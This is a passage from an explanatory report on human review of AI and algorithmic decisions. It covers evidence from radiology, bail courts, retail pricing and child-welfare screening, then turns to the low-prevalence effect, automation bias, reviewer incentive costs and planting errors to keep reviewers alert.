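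The order also affected the AI. Its instructions were to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Yet when it had those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it didn't have them. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion would have to withhold the doctor's answers until the AI had finished.

### Why people keep too much of their own answer

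Bad prompting can't explain losses in experiments where nobody has to prompt the AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Most of them would have improved by copying it, but seeing its estimates made them no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

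The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which by itself would reduce the AI's benefit but could not make it harmful. They also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

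Suppose (with invented numbers) that one patient in ten has pneumonia, and that a certain faint shadow is four times as common in patients who have it as in patients who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of pneumonia at 31%. An AI that has picked up the same shadow will also report 31%, which adds no new information. But a radiologist who counts the AI's report as a second finding will multiply the odds by four again, get 64%, and wrongly conclude that the patient probably has pneumonia. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that even an informative prediction can make people's decisions worse when they misjudge how far the AI's information overlaps with their own.

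Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI. This is a stronger argument against giving radiologists AI help than against radiologists themselves, who had useful information that the AI lacked. Dividing the work in advance remains largely untested, since only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tried it.

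Other reviewers overrate their own judgment. In Krass's interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology study, describes a similar experiment with fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists valued their own readings about right but undervalued the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give weight to their first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate.

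A study of lie detection shows algorithm aversion most clearly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether short personal stories, such as accounts of a car accident or an operation, were true. Each story came with a verdict from an AI lie detector. The researchers invented the detector so they could set its accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for the rest. They excluded anyone who could not recall the figure afterwards, so the people in the results knew how accurate their AI was supposed to be.

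The researchers scored performance by the chance that a randomly chosen lie would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen true story, so guessing scores 0.5. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 and the people using it scored 0.76. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. People without help usually do no better than chance at this task, so the AI probably helped them a great deal, but they still lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, an algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

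On a 100-point scale, participants moved the more accurate AI's verdicts of lying about 17 points towards the truthful end, but moved its verdicts of truthfulness less than three points the other way. The more confident the verdict of lying, the further they moved it. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because a score at the end of a scale can only move towards the middle. Participants also overestimated their own performance, rating it slightly above the 89% accurate AI's on average, and those who rated themselves higher departed further from its verdicts. Some may have been reluctant to call a stranger a liar, which would not affect someone checking invoices.

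People can also make good AI output worse without distrusting the AI. A consultant may admire an AI's draft and still rewrite it to sound like their own work, perhaps cutting an argument they didn't follow. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might persuade someone who distrusts it, although such evidence had limited success with the lie detector. It would do little to help someone who cannot tell which of two paragraphs is better.

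Trusting the AI too much also causes losses. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to put into each project based on how capable the AI seems. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger AI improves their joint results. A worker who underrates the AI puts too much effort into each project, so results improve more slowly. A worker who overrates it puts in too little, and over a certain range a better AI then makes the joint results worse. For a reviewer, overrating the AI would presumably lower the catch rate, and underrating it would raise the wrong-override rate. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show which mistake is more common.

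### Law students who kept up with the AI

Reviewers did better in an experiment much closer to real review. In a default judgment, a court rules for one side because the other has not responded, which is common in debt cases. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

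They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements and quotes supporting passages. After 80 minutes of training and practice, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. When students had the assistant, they saw its recommendations and marked each requirement as satisfied or not, which is close to what a reviewer of AI output does.

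Averaged over the seven requirements, the students with the assistant were correct about 93.7% of the time, those without it 88.4%, and the AI alone 92.7%. The assisted students beat the AI by one to three points on six requirements and lost to it by two points on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues report that these students caught most of the AI's mistakes but also accepted a few that unaided students had avoided. Their lead over the AI was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the large losses in Merali's experiment.

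The same figures suggest that a good reviewer may add little. The AI made about 7.3 errors in every 100 decisions. If the students corrected more than half of those and still finished only one point ahead of the AI, they must have changed at least 2.6 right answers to wrong ones, a wrong-override rate of nearly 3%. They took about 37 seconds over each decision, so each additional right answer took about an hour of review. That hour is well spent if the mistake would have cost someone part of their wages, but it is hard to justify if the creditor could have fixed the mistake by amending a form.

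The design of the assistant probably helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from an AI made no difference on average, but a reviewer can check a quotation with a page reference. A student can confirm the date of a last payment by looking at the page, even if the AI is better at finding that page among 55 others. People who are worse than an AI at producing an answer can therefore still be good at checking it, and experiments in which they produce their own answers will tend to miss this. Checking works less well for a consultant's report, which can't be compared against a single page.

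The students also had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, advantages that court staff lack, although the staff have far more experience. The AI was also wrong 7% of the time, which left the students plenty to correct. If they overruled a much better AI's correct answers at the same rate, they would introduce more errors than they could fix. The trial tested only one version of the assistant, so it doesn't show whether they would overrule a better one less often.

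## When people overrule an AI in real decisions, are they right?

In the few settings where researchers have found a way to check, people who overrule an algorithm are usually wrong to do so. But a minority of people overrule algorithms well, and some kinds of override reliably improve decisions. Most of this evidence comes from algorithms much simpler than today's AI, but the people studied were doing their own jobs, with real defendants, patients and customers. They were also responding to a finished recommendation, which is closer to review than writing a report with a chatbot is.

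### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies, 2025) covers 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, and converted the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing.

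The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. That gives researchers a clear standard for scoring the decisions, but they can apply it only to the 83% of defendants who were released, because no one can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved. When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, the records don't show whether the override prevented a crime or jailed a harmless person.

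This is the selective-outcomes problem, and it can leave the result almost entirely undetermined. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant. Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026) that this assumption fails if judges detain people for reasons the score leaves out, which is what a good override would involve.

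The bail study gets round the problem by using the court's rota. Defendants were assigned to judges by shift, so judges working the same shifts saw a similar mix of people over time. Their release rates still ranged from a little over 70% to more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if everyone had gone free, including people whom stricter judges detained.

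They then repeated the exercise for a series of risk scores, each time using only defendants below that score, to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released exactly those people. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the fair comparison is with the 85% who have the lowest scores. A judge who overrules the algorithm only out of leniency, and otherwise ranks defendants as it does, will match it on this test, so judges do worse than the algorithm only if they choose the wrong people to release.

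By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The judges the researchers classed as skilled had misconduct rates about 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the rest had rates 3.5 points above it.

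The 90% figure changed little when the researchers varied their method. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 95% when they compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm. The results were also similar for missed court dates alone, which matters because arrests depend partly on where the police look. The 69% figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

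Judges do not always make worse decisions than algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in a real court, where judges saw the score in only some cases. They followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, and their error rates were no different with it than without it. When the researchers compared the judges' own decisions with the score's recommendations, the score did worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no risk. The two studies used different scores in different courts, so any finding that overrides do harm depends partly on the algorithm being overridden.

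### What follow-up scans can prove about radiologists

The largest record of overrides in medicine concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones, so wrongly dismissing an alarm can be fatal. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) examined 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one hospital system that, between 2019 and 2022, introduced an AI to flag suspected clots.

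Once they had the AI, the radiologists agreed with it on 96.7% of scans. In 1.7% only the AI found a clot, and in 1.6% only the radiologist did. Because clots are uncommon, that 1.7% is about one in six of the AI's alarms. The radiologists rejected 30% of alarms in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Some radiologists rejected half of the alarms and others accepted nearly all of them, even after five years.

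The fall from 30% to 12% has two obvious explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the alarms were usually right, or they may have got used to deferring to the AI. According to the paper, the data fit both. The share of scans in which radiologists diagnosed a clot stayed at about 10%, and death rates barely moved, so neither figure helps to choose between the two explanations.

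Follow-up scans may show who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had also read, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the second in 54% of cases, and both found one in 15%. In the rest, the radiologist again saw a clot and the AI did not. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's alarm on the first scan, both found no clot on the second in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%.

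The second scan is an unreliable check on the first, so the 54% may differ from the share of these diagnoses that were wrong, and the 31% from the share of rejected alarms that were right. A patient diagnosed with a clot normally gets blood-thinning drugs, and the clot may be gone by the next scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot the first time, both saw one again in only 36% of second scans. A clot on the second scan may also have formed after the first. The second reading comes from another radiologist-and-AI pair, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

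The patients who had a second scan are also few and unusual. The percentages imply that they include only about 48 whose diagnosis the AI disputed and about 26 for whom the radiologist rejected the AI's alarm. Only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan, compared with 9.4% of those in whom the radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot. Doctors presumably order another scan when a patient stays ill or the first result leaves them unsure. The outcome is missing for all other patients, as it is for detained defendants.

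A second scan can show that a disagreement deserves another look. To prove that an override was wrong, specialists would have to reread the original images, without knowing what the radiologist or the AI had said, and decide whether a clot was visible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan instead to use the gradual introduction of the AI and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists, much as the bail study used the court's rota.

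### Overrides in retail

A shop can block overrides at random and measure the effect on profit, an experiment that a court or hospital can't easily justify. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha did a version of this at a car parts retailer that let its merchants overrule a data-driven decision tool. They report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) that the overrides significantly reduced profitability, by 5.77%.

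Within that average, the merchants beat the tool on products in the growth stage, whose sales were still taking off, but did worse than the tool on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that the tool learned from past sales, and a growing product has few of them. A merchant may know from customers or suppliers that a part is about to sell well, but has little to add about a part that has sold steadily for ten years.

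*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments run by the fashion retailer Zalando, which employs three of the paper's four authors. Algorithms set nearly all of Zalando's prices, but category managers, who each specialise in one kind of clothing, can lower them. These overrides covered about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue.

For the first experiment, the company compared the expected profit margin at each manager's proposed price with the margin at the algorithm's price, and selected the half of the overrides that looked worst. These covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It then blocked a random share of these overrides for 15 days without telling the managers. Prices on the affected products rose by 30%, sales fell by 65%, and profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is less dramatic than the percentage suggests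 because the starting profit was small. Half of these products, taken together, were losing money at the managers' prices.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no clear change. The average change in profit again combined opposite effects. Blocking overrides with above-median predicted quality reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to raise it, although this time the increase was not statistically significant.

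Huelden and colleagues blame the poor overrides partly on scale, because a manager proposes a single discount for all countries while the algorithm sets a price for each. But the two-week experiment may have been too short to judge the managers fairly. They told the researchers that they sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and an experiment that ends before the season does measures the margin lost on discounted coats but not the cost of coats that never sell.

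### What the reviewer knows and the AI doesn't

The best argument for letting people overrule a more accurate AI, as growing products suggest, is that an AI that is better on average can still be wrong about a case in which the reviewer has information it lacks. Economists call this private information, even when it isn't secret. It could be a threat that the defendant made against a witness, or a fashion that began last week, if the AI's inputs don't include it.

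The more reliable the AI, the stronger this information has to be. In the notation used earlier, reviewers correctly override a share p·d of all outputs and wrongly override a share (1−p)·w, so most overrides are right only if d/w is greater than (1−p)/p. If the AI is wrong in one case in 10, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. If it is wrong in one case in 100, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Reviewers might meet that standard when they have a decisive fact that the AI never saw, but they rarely will with only a vague sense that something is off. A lower ratio can still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a wrong override.

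A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline, staff decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, software also showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, for the risk that the child would be the subject of another call or have to leave home. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the calls with the highest scores. The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the facts behind the score, so staff had been seeing wrong scores, though most were off by only a little.

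De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the scores that staff should have seen. Among calls displayed with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest they chose well. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the software had understated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

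Staff did less well when the score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with a correct score. In the top category, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call, they investigated 57% of the calls the software had wrongly placed there, compared with 66% of all calls in the category.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had unusual advantages. They had heard the call, could open the same records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before the score existed. A reviewer who can see the source material is well placed to catch an AI that has lost some of its inputs, but that doesn't mean they would catch one that had the right facts and drew a subtly wrong conclusion.

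The staff may also have been ignoring some of the scores rather than correcting them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A worker who decides from the call and the records alone will seem good at resisting faulty scores, even without noticing any faults. Inattention can't fully explain the results in Allegheny County, because decisions there moved towards the score after it was introduced, especially for very high and very low risks. For the child, it makes little difference whether the worker spotted the error or never looked at the score.

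Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later version of the study, also reports that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

### Why the same information helps some people and misleads others

Bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them did worse because of it. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the skilled judges and another to imitate the rest, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm. But the skilled judges themselves did better than their model, and the other judges did worse than theirs. Since both groups treated the shared facts alike, the difference probably comes from how they used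 the extra information.

The weaker judges were harder on defendants who lived out of state or had no telephone number, although these facts indicate little about risk. They were also more willing to release people with a violent charge or a warning from the pretrial officer, which are better indicators of risk. Unrelated events affected their decisions too. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate didn't change. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the skilled ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

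Critics of review have a good answer to the private-information argument, which is to give the AI the information. The pretrial officer's warning was already on the form the judges read, so a better algorithm could have used it. The bail researchers recommend adding whatever the skilled judges rely on. The reviewers' advantage should shrink as AI systems read more of the file, but it will remain where the information reaches a person first, as with a phone call to the hotline, or where nobody writes it down.

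Reviewers also need to find out which of their overrides were mistakes, which is hard for bail judges. A judge may hear that someone they released has been rearrested, but will never hear that someone they detained would have caused no trouble, so a judge who is too strict gets no sign of it. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told the outcome after each case, and considerably worse in studies where they weren't. An organisation could create some feedback by blocking a small random share of overrides, as Zalando did, and showing reviewers what happened next. That would be acceptable when setting the price of a coat, but much harder to defend in decisions about a child or a patient.

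### Can an organisation pick its good reviewers in advance?

If one reviewer in ten improves on the algorithm, the obvious policy is to let that reviewer overrule it and hold the others to its recommendations. Reviewers' skill does seem to last. When the bail researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise, which luck alone would not produce.

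Identifying the skilled judges is harder. Years of experience, politics, a law degree and frequency of overrides did not predict skill. A past career in the police was the only trait that did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues consider their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to rely on.

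The problem is worse because good reviewers are rare. Suppose that six of the 62 judges are better than the algorithm and that a test classifies 80% of each group correctly (the 80% is invented). About five of the six good judges would pass, but so would about 11 of the other 56. More than two thirds of the judges who passed would then do harm by overruling the algorithm. A stricter test would pass fewer bad judges but would need more cases, and an organisation that replaces its staff or its AI every year or two may never collect enough.

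Zalando's approach rates each override instead of the person making it. The company already had a forecast of what every product would earn at every price, so it could estimate what an override would cost before allowing it. This worked well enough to separate profitable overrides from harmful ones, and it doesn't require a long record for each manager. But the forecast uses only the information available to the algorithm. If a manager cuts a price because of a trend that isn't yet in the data, the cut will look like a mistake, and a strict filter will block the overrides that the company employs the manager to make.

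## Can reviewers stay alert when errors are rare?

A reviewer who catches 60% of an AI's errors when errors are common will probably catch a smaller share when they are rare. People get worse at finding things as those things become rarer, they rely more on an adviser that is more accurate, and they become less likely to be rewarded for checking carefully. An organisation can partly counteract all of these effects, mainly by planting errors for its reviewers to find, but this doesn't make review any quicker.

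### Missing what is seldom there

Psychologists call the first problem the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task with no time limit on each image. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the volunteers detected about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when one in 100 did.

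Experts doing their normal work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read just the 100 planted scans in a single session, so that half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists.

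The two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But they would presumably try harder when they thought a real patient was waiting, so motivation is unlikely to explain the result.

AI error rates can be below 1%, and each kind of error is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

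People could miss rare targets because they see them less clearly or because they become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, separated these explanations in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no clear effect on people's ability to tell targets from everything else (g = 0.13), but it made them much more willing to say that no target was present (g = −1.80). The size of this shift is probably overestimated, since smaller studies reported larger shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention instead.

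A reviewer who is more inclined to say "nothing wrong here" also raises fewer false alarms. In the mammography study, radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy scans in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance. Suppose the insurer's staff from the earlier example changed in the same proportions, so that their catch rate fell from 60% to 48% and their wrong-override rate from 1% to 0.74%. With an AI error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $500 per missed error, review would lose $3.27 per draft instead of $3.49, because the savings from fewer wrong overrides would exceed the losses from more missed errors. The rarity effect does the most damage when missed errors are expensive. If each one cost $5,000, the gain from review would shrink from about $10 per draft to $7.50.

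These experiments used pictures, and checking an AI's written work may differ. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people sorted items one at a time, without feedback. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline items as part of it, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. An editor whose AI has nearly stopped making mistakes might similarly start "correcting" harmless phrasing while feeling as vigilant as ever, which would raise the wrong-override rate.

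### Leaning on a better AI

Because of automation bias, the share of errors reviewers catch depends on how good they believe the AI is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether a better AI could make its users perform worse. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken a maths test for an international survey, so he could score every decision.

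He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. They were also more accurate than recruiters with the good AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, because they could improve on weak advice. When experienced recruiters had the perfect AI, thinking for themselves made their decisions worse.

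The experiment is good evidence that people check a better AI less. It's weaker evidence for choosing a worse AI, because an organisation with a very good one could also use it without a human. Like most of the earlier experiments, it tested people making decisions with AI advice, not approving finished work.

Dell'Acqua's model shows how a better AI can lower accuracy without anyone being careless. Suppose that a check always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter thinks it is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI has a 15% chance of being wrong about a candidate, the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the recruiter accepts its answer without checking, and accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

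The recruiter is still better off, because the saved effort is worth more to them than avoiding the extra mistakes. The employer may not be, because it usually has more at stake than the person checking, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. Qi and Wang cite a similar model of sales forecasting, in which a prediction machine may lead managers to put less effort into their own forecasts.

An AI's suggestion can also mislead people who do look at the evidence. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one.

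Attention also doesn't help someone who can't recognise the error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online difficult questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions where the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This help raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%).

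Nearly all of the clear improvement came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Participants had mostly learned to adopt the AI's correct answers. The AI was wrong on more than 60% of the questions, so participants can't have missed most of its mistakes because errors were rare. Planting errors or paying bonuses would not have given them the knowledge they lacked. Professionals checking work in their own field should do better.

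### What a careful check has to pay

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that more reliable AI makes careful reviewers more expensive. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative has published a summary of their work.

An employer can't see how hard a reviewer is thinking, so it has to reward results. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a careful check costs the reviewer e = $2 in time and effort, and that it raises the catch rate from 10% to 90%, an increase of Δd = 0.8. The extra care makes a difference only when the AI has made an error, which happens with probability p. If the reviewer earns a reward R for each error caught, being careful adds p·Δd·R to their expected earnings. This covers the effort only if:

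R ≥ e / (p·Δd)

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 25 careful checks produce one extra catch, so the reward must be at least $50. At an error rate of 0.1%, an extra catch takes 1,250 checks, and the reward must be at least $2,500.

This costs the employer less than it seems to if the employer pays only for real catches, because these are rare. A careful reviewer catches 90% of errors, so the rewards average $2.25 per output at either error rate. But someone who checks 50 outputs a day would come across an error only about once in 20 working days when p is 0.1%. Few people would accept income this irregular, and a $2,500 bounty would tempt some reviewers to invent errors.

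The cost rises sharply when the employer rewards every correct final output, because most of those outputs were correct before the reviewer saw them. A correct output must still earn the reviewer $2,500 more than a wrong one to make careful review worthwhile, so the employer pays about $2,500 for nearly every output, and the total cost grows in proportion to 1/p.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. If pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the payment needed to keep reviewers careful grows without limit as the AI improves. The proof covers random spot checks as well as bonuses for high overall accuracy. A spot check helps little because a random sample of a very good AI's work is nearly all correct, whether or not the reviewer read it.

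For these more general schemes, however, the proof sets a much lower minimum, which grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 5% to 0.1%, this minimum rises about 2.3-fold for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, while the simple reward rises 50-fold. The actual cost may be well above the minimum, but the general proof does not show that review is already unaffordable at today's AI error rates.

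The theory also assumes that reviewers weigh only money and effort. Many professionals would check a patient's scan carefully without a bonus, although according to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. Experiments suggest that money helps but has side effects. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but rarity had a stronger influence than reward. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses tied to the AI's confidence improved the results of people working with it. The bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, so people finished fewer tasks, and could lead people to rely less on an AI that was clearly better.

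Checking AI output can also discourage reviewers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, where their judgment could make a difference.

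Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to respond to the paradox by delaying advanced AI, or by using it without human review and accepting occasional failures. Others may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, as the weaker AI did for Dell'Acqua's recruiters. This way of keeping reviewers alert has a serious drawback, since they will miss some of the additional errors.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

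Seeded errors give reviewers something to find without letting more real errors through. The employer knows where the seeded errors are, so it can measure the catch rate and remove any that the reviewer misses. If it plants errors in 2% of outputs and the AI is wrong in another 0.1%, a reviewer who can't tell them apart faces an error rate of 2.1%. The required reward falls from $2,500 to $2/(0.021 × 0.8), or about $119.

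Yin and colleagues propose paying the bonus only for planted errors. The bonus would then be $125 in this example. The employer already knows the right answers, so it doesn't have to investigate every correction. The bonus also stays at $125 however good the AI becomes, because it depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors and save their effort for those. An employer can plant errors by altering correct outputs, which is easy but may leave clues, or by reusing the AI's past mistakes, which are harder to recognise but accumulate slowly if the AI is very good. Yin and colleagues argue that reviewers normally can't recognise a plausible error without doing the check the employer wants. In their tests, the scheme cut the budget needed for labelling data by about 70% to 80%, but the reviewers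 were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes.

Planted targets have modestly improved people's detection of rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to find a T among Ls or an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment, adding 50 trials with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised the detection rate on the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

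The improvement also depended on what the researchers planted. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, but gave no sign that people searched more of the display. If this carries over to documents, reviewers whose employer plants only wrong figures would learn to look at figures but might still miss an invented quotation.

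Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger rarity effect, probably because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An employer should therefore give immediate feedback on planted errors but not congratulate reviewers on every correct approval.

A planting rate of 2% may be enough for the incentive to work but too low to change how people search. Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share of scans with cancer from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect their radiologists' performance. Becker and colleagues planted a quarter of all trials in their experiment with students. An employer that used that rate would have to plant one error for every three real outputs, which would give reviewers a third more work.

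Even a high rate of planted errors doesn't guarantee better judgment. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same amount of reading time, with young adults searching for simulated tumours. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets led to more detections but also more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell tumours from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The equivalent for a reviewer of AI output would be catching more errors but also wrongly overriding more correct output.

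Other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised detection, which was to give people short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

Airports have the most practical experience with planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes airport software that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. Many countries require the system, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low may have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had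 not, and screeners found the work more engaging.

This is encouraging because the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps or which settings work best. Airports also know roughly what they are looking for, whereas a company can plant the kinds of error its AI has made before but not a kind that nobody has thought of yet.

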